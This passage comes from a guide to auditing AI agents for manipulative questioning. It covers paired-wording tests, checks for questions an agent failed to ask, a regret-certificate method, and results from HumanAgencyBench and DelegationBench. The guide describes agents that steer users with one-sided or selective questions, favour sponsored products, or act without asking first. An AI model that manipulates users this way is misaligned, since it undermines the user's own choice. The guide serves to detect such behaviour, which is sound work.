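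The test needs hundreds of people with similar requests, and many of them get a leading question, so auditors should use practice folders. With fewer people, each person can answer both versions. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* used this design to compare two ways of choosing questions. Half of the participants started with one set and the rest with the other, and everyone answered "memory-cleansing" questions in between.

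The average gap between answers to two versions of a question can be small even when an agent steers people, if it steers only the few who are easy to influence, so auditors should also compare groups of users. Errors that users make with both versions, such as picturing the wrong folder, create no gap. A simulated user that takes every answer from a hidden instruction also shows no gap, because it answers both versions the same way.

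Auditors should record the question as it appears on the principal's screen. They should also test the agent while it works, because an agent that can explain when to ask may still not ask. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 scenarios about when agents should ask before acting, found that every model tested stopped to ask less often when it acted than when it judged proposed actions.

### Finding the question nobody asked

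Comparing wordings won't reveal selective questioning, because each question may be fair on its own. An auditor has to check the whole dialogue for what the agent didn't ask. In Li's test, a judge that considered only whether the recommendation fitted the answer would have passed all 20 one-sided conversations.

Before reading the dialogue, the auditor should list the facts and preferences that could change the decision. For the folder, these might include signed contracts, colleagues who use the files, and whether a backup exists. The auditor then marks which of these the agent asked about and which the principal volunteered, and checks whether a plausible answer about any of the others would have changed what the agent did. This takes time and knowledge of the subject, and it fails if the auditor overlooks the same thing as the agent. The task was easier for Li's judge because each product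 had only three qualities.

Li also tested an automatic check called a regret certificate. After a user says that quality $j$ matters more than quality $k$, a program calculates for each option $a$

$$R(a \mid j \succeq k) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta_{jk}}\left[\max_{a'} U_\theta(a') - U_\theta(a)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is a set of weights that the user might give to the qualities, $\Theta_{jk}$ contains every set that fits the answer, and $U_\theta(a)$ is how good option $a$ is for a user with weights $\theta$. $R$ is the most that any user with weights in $\Theta_{jk}$ could lose by getting $a$ instead of their best option. The program picks the option with the smallest $R$ and certifies it if $R$ is at most 0.05. Otherwise the assistant asks a neutral question.

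The headphones from the earlier example show why one-sided questions seldom lead to a certificate.

| Question | Honest reply | Option with smallest $R$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort or battery life? | Comfort | B | 0.528 |
| Sound or comfort? | Comfort | B | 0.028 |
| Sound or comfort? | Sound | A | 0.023 |

Someone who prefers comfort to battery life might still care only about sound. For that user, A would be worth 0.900 and B only 0.373, so B gets no certificate. If the agent then asks whether sound or comfort matters more and the reply is "comfort", that user is ruled out, and the most any remaining user can lose by getting B is 0.028.

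In the 40 test cases, the program certified a product 34 times after neutral questions and 16 times after targeted ones. In the other 24 targeted cases (60%), the assistant also had to ask a neutral question, which made the conversation longer. The average loss across all the targeted cases was then 0.0008, the same as when the assistant started with the neutral question. The program also failed to certify 12 of the 16 sponsored products that were best for the user.

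An auditor could still use the certificate as a warning that a reply has left the decision open. But the certificate requires a known formula for each option's value and is valid only if replies are honest. After a yes to "Do you want the files deleted?", it gives deletion a worst-case regret of 0, even though a principal who said yes by mistake would lose 90 points.

### HumanAgencyBench and later tests

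*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 AI assistants on six ways of supporting people's control over their own lives. Two of these are asking clarifying questions and not manipulating people's values. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote and screened requests, of which the researchers kept 500. Another model, o3, scored the assistants' responses by deducting points for listed faults.

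In the test of clarifying questions, each request left out crucial information. The assistants averaged 12.8%, and twelve of them scored below 10%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, far above the rest, but its score fell with almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit.

In the test of value manipulation, users had unusual values, such as caring about palindromic numbers, and had to choose between those values and a conventional benefit such as money. Assistants lost points for steering users towards the conventional benefit. The average score was 41.6%. Meta's models scored highest, at 56.2%, and Anthropic's scored lowest, at 23.3%. Anthropic's models nevertheless had the best overall score across the six tests.

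People disagree about what supports someone's agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the responses, the average person's agreement with the others was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between o3 and the people's average rating was higher, at 0.58.

These models are now old, and newer tests measure somewhat different things. DelegationBench focuses on when agents ask, and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) applies many measures of AI's effects on people to the same conversations. An assistant that scores high on HumanAgencyBench's clarification test asks for missing information, but it may still word its questions to favour one answer. To find out whether an agent's questions steer its users, a developer still needs to compare opposed wordings.
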